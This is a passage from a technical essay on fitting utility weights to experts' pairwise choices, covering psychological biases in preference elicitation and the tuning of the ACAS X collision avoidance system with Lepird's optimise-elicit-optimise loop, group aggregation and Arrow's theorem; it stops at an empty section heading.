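Experience does not remove the effect. Lichtenstein and Slovic found in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* that casino patrons in Las Vegas reversed their preferences in the same way.

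### What a pairwise query avoids and what it keeps

A team that uses only pairwise queries never asks the expert to state an amount, so it avoids the error of starting from one number and adjusting too little. But choices have their own biases, so the team may still not find the expert's true weights. Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic demonstrated one such bias in 1988 with two road safety programmes. One programme would limit deaths to 500 a year for $55 million, and the other would limit them to 570 for $12 million. About two thirds of participants chose the safer programme. Other participants saw the same figures with one cost missing and filled in the amount that would make the programmes equally attractive. Nearly all of their answers implied that the cheaper programme was better.

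The researchers concluded that when people choose between options, they give extra weight to the attribute they consider most important, perhaps because that makes the choice easy to justify. In collision avoidance that attribute is surely collision risk, so pairwise queries may give a higher w than asking designers how many alerts a given reduction in risk is worth.

Pairwise queries do help with scaling weights to the range of each metric. In 1993 Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber found that people who state weights directly adjust them too little when a metric's range changes. An expert who compares designs never states a weight, so the team can calculate the weights and adjust them for the range. The same problem can return if the expert sees scaled scores, because widening a metric's range makes the same difference between two designs look smaller. The expert should therefore see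 the metrics in their original units.

Original units can be hard to grasp too. Two of the ACAS X metrics in Lepird's thesis averaged about 26 in a million and 2 in a million. In 2001 Howard Kunreuther, Nathan Novemsky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to judge the safety of a chemical plant whose chance of a fatal accident was 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. Each person saw only one of these figures, and the judgements hardly differed. People told the risks apart better when they could compare them with detailed descriptions of more familiar ones, such as car accidents.

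A pairwise query puts two rates side by side, so an expert can see which is lower, but they must still judge how much the difference matters. Going from 2 in a million to 1 in a million halves the risk but lowers it by only 1 in a million. An expert who thinks in ratios and one who thinks in differences could give opposite answers about the same designs.

Some people refuse to make the trade. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Philip Tetlock and colleagues, 2000) described a hospital administrator who could spend money on saving a boy's life or on other hospital needs. Participants disapproved of an administrator who deliberated for a long time, even if he saved the boy. When the choice was between the lives of two boys, long deliberation improved their opinion of him.

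A pairwise query reduces this problem because both designs carry some risk and nobody has to state how much risk they would accept in exchange for other benefits. The answers still imply an exchange rate, and the expert may know it. An expert who refuses to trade will always choose the safer design. In the example, this gives the ranking D, A, B, C, which fits any w above 2/3, so the team could mistake the refusal for a high weight. To check, the team can offer a tiny reduction in risk in return for a huge increase in alerts. An expert who still chooses the safer design isn't making a trade-off that a weight can describe.

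The team can also explain that needless alerts endanger lives if they lead pilots to ignore the system. Tetlock's results suggest that people accept a trade between lives more readily than one between lives and convenience. The explanation is legitimate if it is true, but it will probably lower w, so the team should give it to every expert in the same words.

### What a real engineer's answers looked like

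Few studies have measured how well a utility function fits the answers of someone who makes such decisions professionally. *Preference Learning for Real-World Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Lin, Obeng and Bakshy, 2020) did so at Instagram, where engineers test changes to a recommender system and judge the results on several metrics. The abstract refers to engineers, but the description of the method mentions only one, who often decides which changes to launch.

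The researchers took four past experiments, each with 32 to 64 randomly chosen settings of the system. The engineer compared pairs of results on five metrics, shown side by side with confidence intervals. The researchers used *leave-one-out cross-validation*, in which they fitted a function to all the answers but one, predicted the missing answer, and repeated this for each answer. A weighted sum and a Gaussian process each predicted 90% of the answers correctly.

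The engineer said that many of the pairs would never come up in practice because both results were bad. For a second test, the researchers generated 50 results per experiment that were achievable and, judging by the first set of answers, close to the best. The engineer compared 119 pairs of these.

| Pairs | Weighted sum | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 90% | 90% |
| Near the best | 82% | 87% |

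This is modest evidence that the weighted sum was too simple for the choices that mattered. Five percentage points of 119 answers is about six answers, all apparently from one person. The drop from 90% could also be because good designs tend to be close in utility, so even a perfect model would predict fewer of the choices between them.

Models trained on random pairs predicted answers about near-optimal pairs only slightly better than chance. Models trained on near-optimal pairs did significantly better than chance on random pairs, and the Gaussian process did better than the weighted sum. High accuracy on easy questions, such as random pairs, is therefore weak evidence of how well the function will perform near the designs the team might build.

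Question format may affect professionals too. In the test by Zintgraf and colleagues, the two Amsterdam traffic experts agreed after ranking but not after pairwise questions, so at least one of them reached different settings with the two formats. Two experts are too few to tell whether the format or random error caused the difference.

### Why more answers do not remove bias

Suppose an expert's w is 0.62, which makes A better than B by 0.034, and the team asks "A or B?" many times. If the answers are independent and follow the logistic response model with a slope of 10, the expert chooses A 58% of the time. If a poor display makes the same expert answer as if w were 0.54, B appears better by 0.022 and the expert chooses A only 45% of the time. The table gives the probability that most of the answers wrongly favour B.

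| Number of answers | Random error only | Random error and a poor display |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 55% |
| 25 | 20% | 71% |
| 101 | 4% | 87% |
| 401 | Less than 0.1% | 99% |

As the team collects more answers, random errors tend to cancel out, but the bias from the poor display remains, so the team becomes more certain of the wrong conclusion. A Bayesian team would see its posterior narrow around 0.54 and might mistake this for success.

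Assuming the wrong form of utility function has a similar effect. More answers from the expert with the curved utility would determine the best-fitting w very precisely, but the weighted sum would still be wrong.

### Repeating questions

The simplest way to measure random error is to ask some questions twice. If an expert errs independently on 10% of answers, two answers to the same question will differ 18% of the time. Repetition also helps the team judge its model. An expert who repeats their earlier answer 82% of the time may be making 10% errors, in which case even the correct utility function could predict only 90% of new answers. Without repeated questions, there is no way to tell whether the 90% for random pairs at Instagram is the best possible result or could be improved.

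The two answers have to be independent, so the expert must not simply recall the first when giving the second. Tversky mixed in irrelevant gambles and varied which gamble appeared on the left. Regenwetter and colleagues never repeated a pair within five trials of the same set. Their participants needed patience, as each made 818 choices. An aviation expert might agree to repeat five questions out of thirty. Five repeats can reveal serious carelessness but give only a rough error rate.

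Repeating some questions whose answers agree with the fitted function, as well as those whose answers conflict with it, avoids two problems. If the team repeated only the questions whose answers conflict, slips that happen to agree with the function would stay in the data. The expert would also soon learn that a repeated question means "wrong answer", and might change a considered judgement to please the team.

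Some contradictions arise because an expert who thinks two designs are equally good but must pick one may pick differently each time. Regenwetter and colleagues argue that such forced choices can produce false evidence of cycles, and recommend allowing "indifferent" as an answer. The team then needs a response model that handles ties.

### Showing the expert a contradiction

A team can also show experts their conflicting answers and ask which they want to change. Lichtenstein and Slovic did this with 11 of the 14 students who had played for real money. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and two refused to change anything. The other three changed an answer only after hearing about a *money pump*, a series of trades that each seem acceptable but together leave the person with the same bets and less money.

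A published transcript of one interview by Lichtenstein and Slovic shows how difficult it can be to resolve contradictory answers. A student had chosen a safe bet over a long shot three times, but priced the long shot at 550 points and the safe bet at 400. The interviewer sold him the long shot for 550, exchanged it for the safe bet, and bought that back for 401, which left him 149 points poorer. He agreed that his answers didn't fit together, but he still preferred the safe bet and said that lowering his price for the long shot below 400 would be "just to make myself look rational". The interview ended without a settled answer.

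An expert who revises an answer under this sort of pressure may just want to end the conversation. The team should therefore show the conflicting answers without saying which one doesn't fit the model, and accept "both are right" as a reply. That reply would be correct for the expert with curved utility, because "C over B" and "D over B" conflict only if utility is a weighted sum. In that case the team should change the form of the function instead of the answers. If the answers form a cycle, however, no utility function can fit them all, so at least one has to be changed or dropped to obtain one.

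### Including an error rate

Response models and slack let the team keep contradictory answers without asking the expert to revise them, but the team still has to decide how much error to allow. Lepird fixed the noise parameter at 0.1 for the aviation experts' answers. A team that repeats questions could estimate the noise from how much the answers to the same question differ.

A team can mistake a utility function of the wrong form for errors by the expert. If the team fitted a weighted sum to the curved expert's answers, one answer in six would contradict it, and the team might conclude that this expert errs 17% of the time, even though repeating the questions would show no errors. Regenwetter and colleagues raise a similar objection to an earlier analysis of cycles, which preserved transitive preferences only by allowing estimated error rates above 25%. When the fitted error rate is much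 higher than the rate from repeated questions, the team should doubt the utility function.

Another option is to keep a set of plausible utility functions and base the decision on the worst case in the set, as *Preference Robust Ordinal Priority Approach with Preference Elicitation under Incomplete Information* (Wang, 2024) does for problems such as choosing an emergency supplier. This protects the team against vague or variable preferences, but not against a bias that moves the whole set away from the expert's considered judgement.

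### Comparing forms on answers held back

The method of the Instagram study can help a team choose the form of the utility function. The team fits a weighted sum, a curved additive function and perhaps a function with interactions to most of the answers, then counts how many of the remaining answers each function predicts correctly. A more flexible function always matches the answers used to fit it at least as well as any simpler function it contains, but it may predict new answers worse.

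If the expert answered the same question twice, the team has to hold back both answers together. Otherwise, a flexible function could predict one answer by memorising the other. The questions should also resemble the choices the team will face. In the Instagram study, the two models tied on random pairs, so a team that tested only those pairs would have had no reason to consider a curved function.

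With 30 answers, each one counts for more than three percentage points, so a difference of one or two answers means little. Questions designed to separate the forms need fewer answers. For example, one question can compare A with B, and another can compare two new designs at (0.4, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.2). In both pairs, the safer design has 0.3 less risk and 0.4 more alerts, so any weighted sum must favour the safer design in both pairs or in neither. The expert with the curved utility prefers the safer design, A, in the first pair but the quieter design in the second. If the expert gives the same answers when asked again, the team can reject the weighted sum using only these two questions.

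These checks would not reveal the swayed expert's bias, because all six answers fit a weighted sum and a function fitted to five of them would probably predict the sixth. The model that predicts answers most accurately leads to the worst choice of design in this example.

### Showing event counts

The team can only find an effect of the display by changing it. One promising change is to replace tiny rates with expected numbers of events. If a fleet has 5 million encounters a year, collision rates of 2.2 and 1.8 per million encounters become 11 and 9 expected collisions a year, which are much easier to weigh against the number of needless alerts in the same period.

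The counts depend on the period the team chooses. Over ten years, the same designs would have 110 and 90 collisions, and over a month fewer than one each. In 1997 Kimihiko Yamagishi found that people rated a cause of death as riskier when it killed 1,286 people out of 10,000 than when it killed 24.14 out of 100, although the second rate is almost twice as high. Large counts can therefore make a risk seem too big, just as tiny rates can make it seem too small. Both metrics should cover the same fleet and period, and the team should try more than one period.

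Simulated encounters may be more dangerous than ordinary flights because engineers choose them to test the system. Multiplying a simulated collision rate by the number of real flights would then greatly exaggerate the expected number of collisions. The team has to convert the simulated rate to a rate for ordinary flights first, and tell the expert how uncertain the result is.

If an expert's answers change with the display, the team has found a bias but does not yet know which display is better. It can show the expert both versions together and ask for a decision. The expert may have a reason for choosing one answer, such as having misread the exponent in the other version. If the expert has no reason, the team has two sets of weights from one person, and no assumed error rate will reconcile them.

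### Whether there is a true utility function to find

The psychologist Paul Slovic drew a more radical conclusion from such results in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). He argued that people often have no ready-made preferences for unfamiliar or complex options, but construct them while answering, influenced by the method of questioning. If he is right, it is misleading to say that the swayed expert has a true w of 0.62, because the expert may have had no w before seeing the display.

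The objection seems strongest for the questions a safety team asks. Few people have ever had to decide how many needless alerts a small reduction in collision risk is worth. The student in the transcript had only two simple bets to consider, yet he could not say which of his answers expressed his real preference.

Some decision analysts accept the objection and change their aim. In 1993, Robin Gregory, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that an analyst should work like an architect helping to build a defensible set of values, rather than an archaeologist digging up existing ones. The analyst helps the expert understand the metrics, consider the same trade-off from several sides, and resolve conflicting answers. The result is good if the expert can explain it and still accepts it after seeing what it implies.

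This reply gives the team a workable standard, but also more influence over the outcome. An analyst who explains the danger of needless alerts before the first question will probably obtain a lower w than one who starts by describing a collision. Two analysts could therefore help the same expert reach different positions, both well argued.

The team can test for this by having different analysts question similar experts or changing the order of the explanations. If w stays between 4/7 and 2/3 under every reasonable procedure, A remains the best of the four designs whether the experts discovered or constructed their preferences. If some procedures give a w of 0.45 and others 0.62, the choice between C and A depends on the procedure, and whoever approves the system needs to know that.

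## Tuning an aircraft collision avoidance system

The people who compared designs of ACAS X included some from the organizations that decide whether the system may fly. Lepird fitted weights to their answers and used those weights to guide a computer search that ran for several months.

### How TCAS and ACAS X decide

TCAS follows fixed rules. As Katz and colleagues explain, it extends the paths of both aircraft in straight lines. If the aircraft will soon pass too close, it compares a standard climb with a standard descent, allowing five seconds for the pilot to respond. It picks the direction that gives more vertical separation, then the mildest instruction in that direction that still keeps the aircraft far enough apart. Many further rules cover poor sensor data and unexpected manoeuvres, and changing one can affect collisions and alerts in ways that are hard to predict. Holland, Kochenderfer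 and Olson (2013) report in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* that version 7.1 contained only a few changes but took nearly six years to develop and validate.

ACAS X uses a table instead of rules. A situation consists of the relative altitude, the vertical rates of both aircraft, the time until they lose horizontal separation, and the instruction already in force. For each situation, the table lists the expected future penalty for every possible instruction. Engineers compute these penalties in advance by working backwards from the moment of closest approach. In flight, the system estimates the situation once a second, averages the penalties over the situations it might be in, and issues the instruction with the lowest average.

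Engineers set the penalties for collisions and for issuing, strengthening or reversing an instruction. *On the Validation of a UAV Collision Avoidance System* (Zou, Alexander and McDermid, 2016) gives a simplified example with a penalty of 10,000 for a collision, a penalty of 100 for climbing or descending, and a reward of 50 for staying level. Collisions aside, manoeuvring therefore scores 150 less than staying level. If this were the only decision, manoeuvring would be worthwhile when it lowered the probability of a collision by more than 1.5 percentage points. Halving the collision penalty would raise that threshold to 3 points, and the system would alert less often.

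Experts' exchange rates could serve as the penalties if the model behind the table matched reality and included everything the experts care about. But the model rounds continuous quantities to a grid and simplifies how pilots and other aircraft behave. The table is optimal only for that model, as Zou and colleagues point out, and when the resulting logic performs badly, it is hard to tell what to change in the model. Engineers therefore test each table in separate simulations and judge it by the results.

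| General term | In ACAS X |
|---|---|
| Design | One set of penalties, with the table computed from it |
| Metric | A simulated result, such as the rate of near-collisions or alerts |
| Weight | The importance of one metric in the utility function |

The experts' answers determine the weights, and the optimiser varies the penalties. A higher weight on alerts makes the optimiser search for penalties that produce fewer alerts, but these may not include a higher penalty for alerting.

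### Where ACAS X stands

Regulators still require TCAS on large aircraft, according to the October 2025 survey by Katz and colleagues. The United States requires it on turbine-powered aircraft with more than 30 seats or a maximum takeoff weight above 15,000 kg. ACAS Xa, a version of ACAS X, is intended to replace it. ACAS Xa flew across the United States for nine months in an operational evaluation, which revealed that its traffic alerts and tracking needed changes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has since issued the order that manufacturers follow to build approved units, and the standards organisations RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe publish the system's performance standards.

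TCAS will remain in use long after airlines start installing ACAS X, so the two systems have to work together. Both coordinate in the same way: one aircraft chooses first and sends the other a "do not climb" or "do not descend" message. Other versions of ACAS X are designed for large and small drones, and ACAS Xr will extend the protection to helicopters. Katz and colleagues think the collision of a regional jet and an Army helicopter over Washington in January 2025 underlined the need for this.

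### Tuning by hand

Two aircraft have a *near-collision* when they come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The main safety metric is the *risk ratio*, the probability of a near-collision with the system divided by the probability without it. Some other metrics, such as the rate of alerts when there is no danger, measure how well the system suits normal operations. Others measure how acceptable it is to pilots, who dislike reversals and instructions to cross the other aircraft's altitude.

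Before Lepird's work, the ACAS X team spent fifteen months tuning the logic without asking anyone for formal comparisons. In each of nine rounds, Holland and colleagues simulated the logic, listed its deficiencies, ranked the improvements they wanted, and changed the penalties by hand or by automatic search. They required ACAS X to do at least as well as TCAS on every metric.

In the first three rounds, ACAS X issued fewer alerts than TCAS but more of the disruptive kind, which make the pilot climb or descend. The team raised the general penalty for alerting and added one that grew with the difference between the aircraft's current vertical rate and the instructed rate. By the ninth round, ACAS X had a risk ratio of 1.48%, compared with 3.60% for TCAS, and issued 28% fewer disruptive alerts. The paper reports 50% fewer alerts overall in its results section but 59% fewer in its abstract.

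So a team can tune a complex system well without an explicit utility function. The requirement to match TCAS set the minimum performance, but the team made an unquantified trade-off whenever it ranked one improvement above another.

### The optimise-elicit-optimise loop

Lepird wanted an automatic search to do more of the work, so he needed a single score. His procedure alternates between searching and asking:

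1. Set the weights by intuition and simulate a first set of designs spread across the possible penalties.
2. Fit a surrogate model, a cheap approximation that predicts the score of designs not yet simulated. Simulate the design with the largest expected improvement over the best so far, update the model, and repeat.
3. After a few weeks, show some of the best designs to the experts and ask which they prefer.
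4. Fit new weights to their answers by Bayesian inference, with the old weights as the prior means.
5. Continue the search with the new weights.

Other researchers had already used such a loop to balance the work along assembly lines. The loop suits slow simulations because the team can store the metric values of every simulated design and, when the weights change, rescore the designs without simulating them again. This matters when evaluating one design takes 512 computing nodes 20 to 25 minutes, which limits the team to about 60 to 70 designs a day.

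### A utility function built around targets

Lepird gave each metric a target and defined its marginal utility function as

uᵢ = exp( (metricᵢ)² / (targetᵢ)² )

The total is the weighted sum p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + …, with a positive weight for each metric.

| Metric as a multiple of its target | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| uᵢ | 1.00 | 1.28 | 2.72 | 4.77 | 9.49 | 54.6 |

The function rises as a metric gets worse, so the optimiser has to minimise it, even though Lepird calls it a utility. He doesn't state this, but his formula for choosing the next design is the one for minimisation, and he describes decreases in the metrics as improvements. However, his formula for the experts' answers assumes that the preferred design has the higher score. A team that uses both formulas has to put a minus sign in front of uᵢ before fitting the weights, or the fit will favour weights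 that contradict the experts' answers. The inequality that appears to be reversed in his linear program would be correct for a score that is minimised.

The curve is steep above the target and nearly flat well below it. Reducing a metric from 1.25 times its target to the target improves the score by 2.05, while reducing it from the target to zero improves the score by only 1.72. The search therefore concentrates on the metrics that miss their targets by the most. The search can also select designs in a dent of the Pareto front. With a target of 0.5 for both metrics and equal weights, the balanced design Q scores 3.35, which is better than the 13.3 that the extreme designs P and R each score.

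The function is still linear in the unknown weights, so the fast version of the Bayesian method applies. But someone has to choose the targets, and the method doesn't use the experts' answers to correct them. Lepird had rejected goal programming partly because the right ideal point was unclear, and choosing twelve targets is a similar problem. The targets also affect what a weight means. At an alert rate of 0.5, lowering the target from 0.5 to 0.4 makes a small further reduction 2.7 times as valuable with the same weight. Lepird published the weights for ACAS X without the targets, so readers can't convert them into exchange rates.

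### A trial with two metrics

Lepird first tried the loop on a small problem with two adjustable penalties and two metrics, the rates of near-collisions and alerts. He simulated 50 designs using weights he set naively. He then split the search into two branches of 50 designs each, one with the original weights and one with weights fitted to an expert's comparisons of the first 50 designs. The 150 simulations took 50 to 63 hours on the grid.

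| Metric | Original weight | Weight after elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Near-collisions | 0.990 | 0.508 |
| Alerts | 0.010 | 0.492 |

The prior for each weight was exponential, with the original weight as its mean. Under that prior, there was about a 1% chance that the weight on alerts would be at least as large, relative to the other weight, as it was in the fit. The expert's answers must therefore have contradicted the original weights quite strongly.

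The branch with the original weights kept searching for safer designs and put too little emphasis on limiting alerts. The branch with the new weights found designs that issued fewer alerts and, in Lepird's judgement, matched the expert's goals far better. He reports the results as box plots, without a statistical test.

Because both branches started from the same designs and had the same number of simulations, extra searching can't explain the difference between them. However, each branch ran only once, and the search is partly random. The original weights were also easy to improve on, because weighting collisions against alerts at 99 to 1 means little once each metric has been divided by its target. The trial confirms that the weights affect which designs the search finds. To check whether the new weights reflected the expert's preferences, Lepird could have mixed the best designs from both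 branches and asked the expert to compare them without revealing which branch each came from.

### The full application

For the full system, Lepird varied the eight most important penalties and measured twelve metrics. After several weeks of searching with intuitive weights, he presented five of the best designs to the international aviation safety community. This included the FAA, the European air traffic research project SESAR, potential manufacturers and pilot associations. They stated preferences between the designs and also commented on them:

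- Metrics 1 and 2 were better than expected.
- Metrics 3 and 4 should improve, if necessary at the expense of metrics 1 and 2.
- Metric 12 needed improvement.

Lepird fit the new weights using only the preferences, then resumed the search. He withheld the names of the metrics to avoid exposing his sponsor's priorities to public judgement. The table gives eight of the twelve metrics, each averaged over the designs found before or after the elicitation. Lower values are better.

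| Metric | Weight before | Weight after | Average before | Average after | Change in average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0750 | 0.0540 | 25.67 per million | 25.66 per million | −0.04% |
| 2 | 0.2250 | 0.0932 | 2.227 per million | 2.228 per million | +0.04% |
| 3 | 0.1225 | 0.1472 | 0.4977 | 0.4657 | −6% |
| 4 | 0.0350 | 0.0589 | 0.4643 | 0.4274 | −8% |
| 6 | 0.0175 | 0.1190 | 0.0033 | 0.0034 | +3% |
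| 9 | 0.1700 | 0.0371 | 0.1356 | 0.1479 | +9% |
| 11 | 0.1000 | 0.0500 | 0.1264 | 0.0123 | −90% |
| 12 | 0.0500 | 0.2320 | 0.0147 | 0.0143 | −3% |

The new weights were consistent with the comments. The weights on metrics 1 and 2 fell relative to those on metrics 3 and 4, and the weight on metric 12 rose. Metrics 3, 4 and 12 improved, while metrics 1 and 2 hardly changed. The sponsors were pleased with the balance among the metrics in the best new designs.

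The values of metrics 1 and 2 are so small that these metrics probably measure near-collisions. If so, the combined weight on safety fell from 0.30 to 0.15, but the designs became no less safe on average.

Other rows are harder to explain. The weight on metric 6 became almost seven times as large, although nobody had asked for an improvement, and the metric got slightly worse. Metric 11 improved by 90% after its weight was halved. No other metric changed by nearly as much, so the reported value of 0.0123 may be a misprint for 0.123, which would be a 3% improvement. If the figure is right, the weights don't explain it. Metric 12 received the largest weight but improved by only 3%. The weights measure how much the experts want each improvement, and the available penalties may not be able to produce it.

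If the weights had driven the results, metrics whose weights rose should have improved and the others should have worsened. Eight of the twelve metrics changed this way, counting the tiny change in metric 2. If a coin toss decided each direction, eight or more would match 19% of the time. This check is rough because the metrics affect each other and a metric can improve even if its weight falls.

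### The missing control run

Lepird warns that the two sets of averages are not independent. The second search began where the first had ended, so some improvement was likely whatever the weights. A fair test would also have continued the search with the old weights, as in the small trial, but he lacked the computing time and staff. He thought it a small assumption that different weights lead to different results. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the elicitation improved the results.

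The averages add to the difficulty because the first search probably included poor designs from the initial spread, while the second could concentrate on promising ones. The team would build only one design, so comparing the best designs from each search would be more useful than comparing the averages.

The agreement with the comments is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because the same people gave the comments and the preferences at the same time. It suggests that the inference worked as intended, but not that these people would give the same answers again. Lepird reports using the loop several more times with similar success, but admits that these are anecdotes rather than data.

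Some checks would have needed no further simulation. He could have left some answers out of the fit and tested whether the fitted weights predicted them. He could also have asked the experts to compare the best old and new designs without telling them which were new.

### What five designs can determine

The experts' answers could settle little, as a short calculation that is not in Lepird's thesis shows. Five designs form only ten distinct pairs, and four differences determine the rest. If g₁ to g₅ are the five lists of twelve marginal utilities, then the other six differences follow from g₁ − g₅, g₂ − g₅, g₃ − g₅ and g₄ − g₅. For example, g₁ − g₂ = (g₁ − g₅) − (g₂ − g₅).

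The differences therefore span at most four directions in a space of twelve weights. In Lepird's response model, with the noise fixed, the weights affect the probability of an answer only through their products with these differences, so they can change in at least eight other independent directions without affecting the probability of any answer. In those directions, the prior determined the result, and the prior came from the intuitive weights that the elicitation was meant to improve.

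If, for example, metrics 6 and 12 had contributed equally to every difference between the five designs, the answers would have depended only on the sum of their weights, and the prior would have determined how that sum was divided. Something like this could explain why the weight on metric 6 rose even though no one asked for it to.

Asking more people about the same five designs would reduce the random error in the four directions but would not add a fifth. More detailed answers would not help much either, because even a perfect ranking of five designs contains at most log₂(120) ≈ 6.9 bits of information, and there are eleven free weights to determine.

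Covering all twelve directions in a single round would take at least thirteen suitably different designs. Three rounds with five new designs each could also cover them, so Lepird's later rounds may have filled some of the gaps. Until all twelve are covered, the team should report which combinations of weights the answers have determined and which still come from the prior. It can check this by repeating the fit with a different prior and seeing which weights change.

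### Treating disagreement as noise

Lepird combined the answers from all the organisations and fitted one set of weights. His model assumes that a single expert's weights vary at random from answer to answer. If the FAA prefers one design and a pilot association prefers the other, the model treats their disagreement as one person's inconsistency.

But Lepird should have expected systematic differences, because he had asked the organisations to answer according to their own stake in the project. Holland and colleagues describe a likely source of disagreement. About half of the TCAS alerts recorded near American airports occur when a pilot keeps 500 feet of vertical separation by sight. That procedure is rare elsewhere, so the FAA has more reason than its European counterparts to reduce those alerts, though both want fewer alerts when aircraft level off.

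When the team pools answers from several organisations, each one's influence depends on how many answers it gives. Suppose two organisations compare A and B, from the original four designs, and one always prefers A while the other always prefers B. If the first gives six of the ten answers, the logistic model with a slope of 10 fits them best at w = 0.63, which makes A the best of the four designs. If it gives only four, the best fit is w = 0.51 and the team chooses B, even though neither organisation's preferences have changed. Giving each organisation the same total influence would prevent this, but that also decides whose interests count, and someone has to justify it.

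### Arrow's theorem

A group might instead try to combine rankings by voting. In the next example, a regulator, the airlines and the pilots each put a weight of 0.6 on the metric they care about most and 0.2 on each of the other two. The regulator cares most about risk, the airlines about alerts and the pilots about reversals. Lower weighted totals are better.

| Design | Risk | Alerts | Reversals | Regulator's total | Airlines' total | Pilots' total |
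|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| F | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| G | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.38 |

The regulator and the airlines prefer E to G, the regulator and the pilots prefer G to F, and the airlines and the pilots prefer F to E. Each body has consistent preferences, but the majority's preferences form a cycle.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this problem is not limited to majority voting. Suppose there are at least three options and at least two people, and a rule turns the people's rankings into one complete and transitive group ranking. The rule can't meet all of these conditions:

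- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y.
- The group's ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x and y, not on their opinions of other options.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

Fitting one utility function to pooled answers always gives a transitive ranking, so it must break a condition. It breaks the condition that the ranking of two options depends only on answers about those two, because every answer affects the weights and the weights affect every pair. In the linear programming example, a single answer about C and A changed the fitted order of A and B. An engineer may accept this, since an answer about one pair is evidence about the trade-offs in another. But when the answers come from different organisations, the vendors' opinion of two designs can reverse the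 group's ranking of two others.

The theorem is less of an obstacle if the possible preferences are restricted. With two metrics and weighted sums, each pair has one value of w at which the options tie, and everyone whose w is above that value gives the same answer. For an odd number of bodies, the majority's ranking therefore always matches that of the body with the middle value of w, so there can be no cycle. With three or more metrics, cycles can occur, as the example shows, and ACAS X has twelve metrics.

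### Whether the theorem applies to engineering design

George Hazelrigg introduced the theorem to engineering in *The Implications of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem on the Optimal Approach to Engineering Design* (1996). He argued that customers with different preferences do not have one consistent preference as a group, so methods that try to satisfy "the customer" can lead to irrational choices. He wanted designers to maximise a single utility function instead, such as the firm's, which accounts for customers' wishes through their effect on demand.

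Michael Scott and Erik Antonsson disagreed in *Arrow's Theorem and Engineering Design Decision Making* (1999), arguing that an engineer usually has to combine criteria, not different people's preferences. Arrow's theorem allows only rankings as input, but a designer can also compare the size of a gain on one criterion with the size of a loss on another. This extra information makes consistent methods of combining criteria possible.

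Maarten Franssen replied in *Arrow's theorem, multi-criteria decision problems and multi-attribute preferences in engineering design* (2005) that Arrow's theorem does apply to combining criteria, even when each criterion can be measured precisely. A design's weight in kilograms, for example, doesn't measure how strongly anyone prefers a lighter design.

Pairwise queries to a single expert avoid much of this dispute because the expert compares whole designs. The team observes the expert's overall preference and looks for weights that reproduce it, rather than constructing that preference from separate rankings on risk and alerts. Franssen's warning still applies to the choice of function, because the expert's preference may not fit any sum of marginal utilities.

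When several organisations are involved, Scott and Antonsson's reply helps only if someone can compare how strongly each one holds its preferences. Pairwise answers don't allow that comparison. They can show that the FAA prefers A to B and the pilots prefer B to A, but not who would lose more. Hazelrigg's objection therefore applies to the pooled answers for ACAS X unless the organisations agree on a common goal or accept one decision-maker.

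### One utility function for each group

The team can instead fit a separate utility function for each organisation. If all of them rank the same design first, the team doesn't need a rule for combining preferences. Otherwise, the team can see which organisations disagree and about which trade-off, information that a pooled fit hides.

Choosing a design still requires a rule. Suppose three bodies have w values of 0.45, 0.48 and 0.62. The first two like C best and the third likes A best. The table shows which of the four original designs each rule selects, and what happens if the third body exaggerates by answering as if its w were 0.95.

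| Rule | Honest answers | Third body exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | C | C |
| Average the weights | B | A |
| Minimise the largest loss to any body | B | A |

Averaging the weights and minimising the largest loss both lead to B, a compromise that none of the bodies likes best. Under either method, the third body can get A, the design it wants, by exaggerating. Exaggerating doesn't help it under majority rule here, but that method ignores how much the third body loses with C. Comparing losses between bodies also requires a common unit, which their answers don't provide.

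Fitting a separate function for each organisation also requires more answers. With ten pairs of designs per organisation, each fit would depend on the prior at least as much as Lepird's pooled fit did. A *hierarchical model* can help by assuming that the organisations' weights differ but come from a common distribution. Estimates for organisations that give few answers then draw on the other organisations' answers, while an organisation that gives many, different answers keeps its own weights.

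Katz and colleagues describe how regulators, manufacturers, aircraft operators, and unions of pilots and controllers discuss the safety and alerting of each ACAS X design in the RTCA and EUROCAE committees. These committees approve standards by consensus, so the final choice did not have to come from a formula. Katz and colleagues mention preference elicitation as a way to find the balance these groups want, citing the article by Lepird and colleagues, but do not say how much the fitted weights influenced the approved logic. Separate utility functions would suit such committees because members could see, before the next months of simulation, which trade-offs they still had to negotiate.

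## From a fitted utility function to a chosen design

The optimiser uses the fitted weights to search for a high-scoring design, and it often returns one that the expert has never seen. The score depends on the fitted utility function and on simulated metrics, which both contain errors. The optimiser tends to move towards designs where those errors raise the score most.

### Designs unlike those the expert compared

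Suppose the expert's true utility is −(0.6 × risk² + 0.4 × alerts²), and the expert compares all six pairs among A, B, C and D without a mistake. The resulting ranking is B, A, C, D, and a weighted sum with w = 0.55 reproduces all six answers. Predicting each answer from the other five would give little reason to doubt the weighted sum, because four of the answers follow with certainty and the other two are close calls.

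The optimiser then finds a new design at (0.78, 0.02).

| Design | Fitted utility, w = 0.55 | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.470 | −0.280 |
| B | −0.455 | **−0.214** |
| C | −0.485 | −0.388 |
| D | −0.505 | −0.406 |
| New design | **−0.438** | −0.365 |

The fitted function ranks the new design first, but the expert would rank it third, well behind B. The new design has fewer needless alerts than any design the expert saw, so the expert's answers don't directly measure the value of cutting the alert score from 0.1 to 0.02. The weighted sum applies the usual exchange rate between alerts and risk to this cut, which makes it worth 0.065 more risk. Starting from C, the expert would accept only 0.004 more risk for it. A single question comparing B with the new design would reveal the error.

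### Designs whose utility is overestimated

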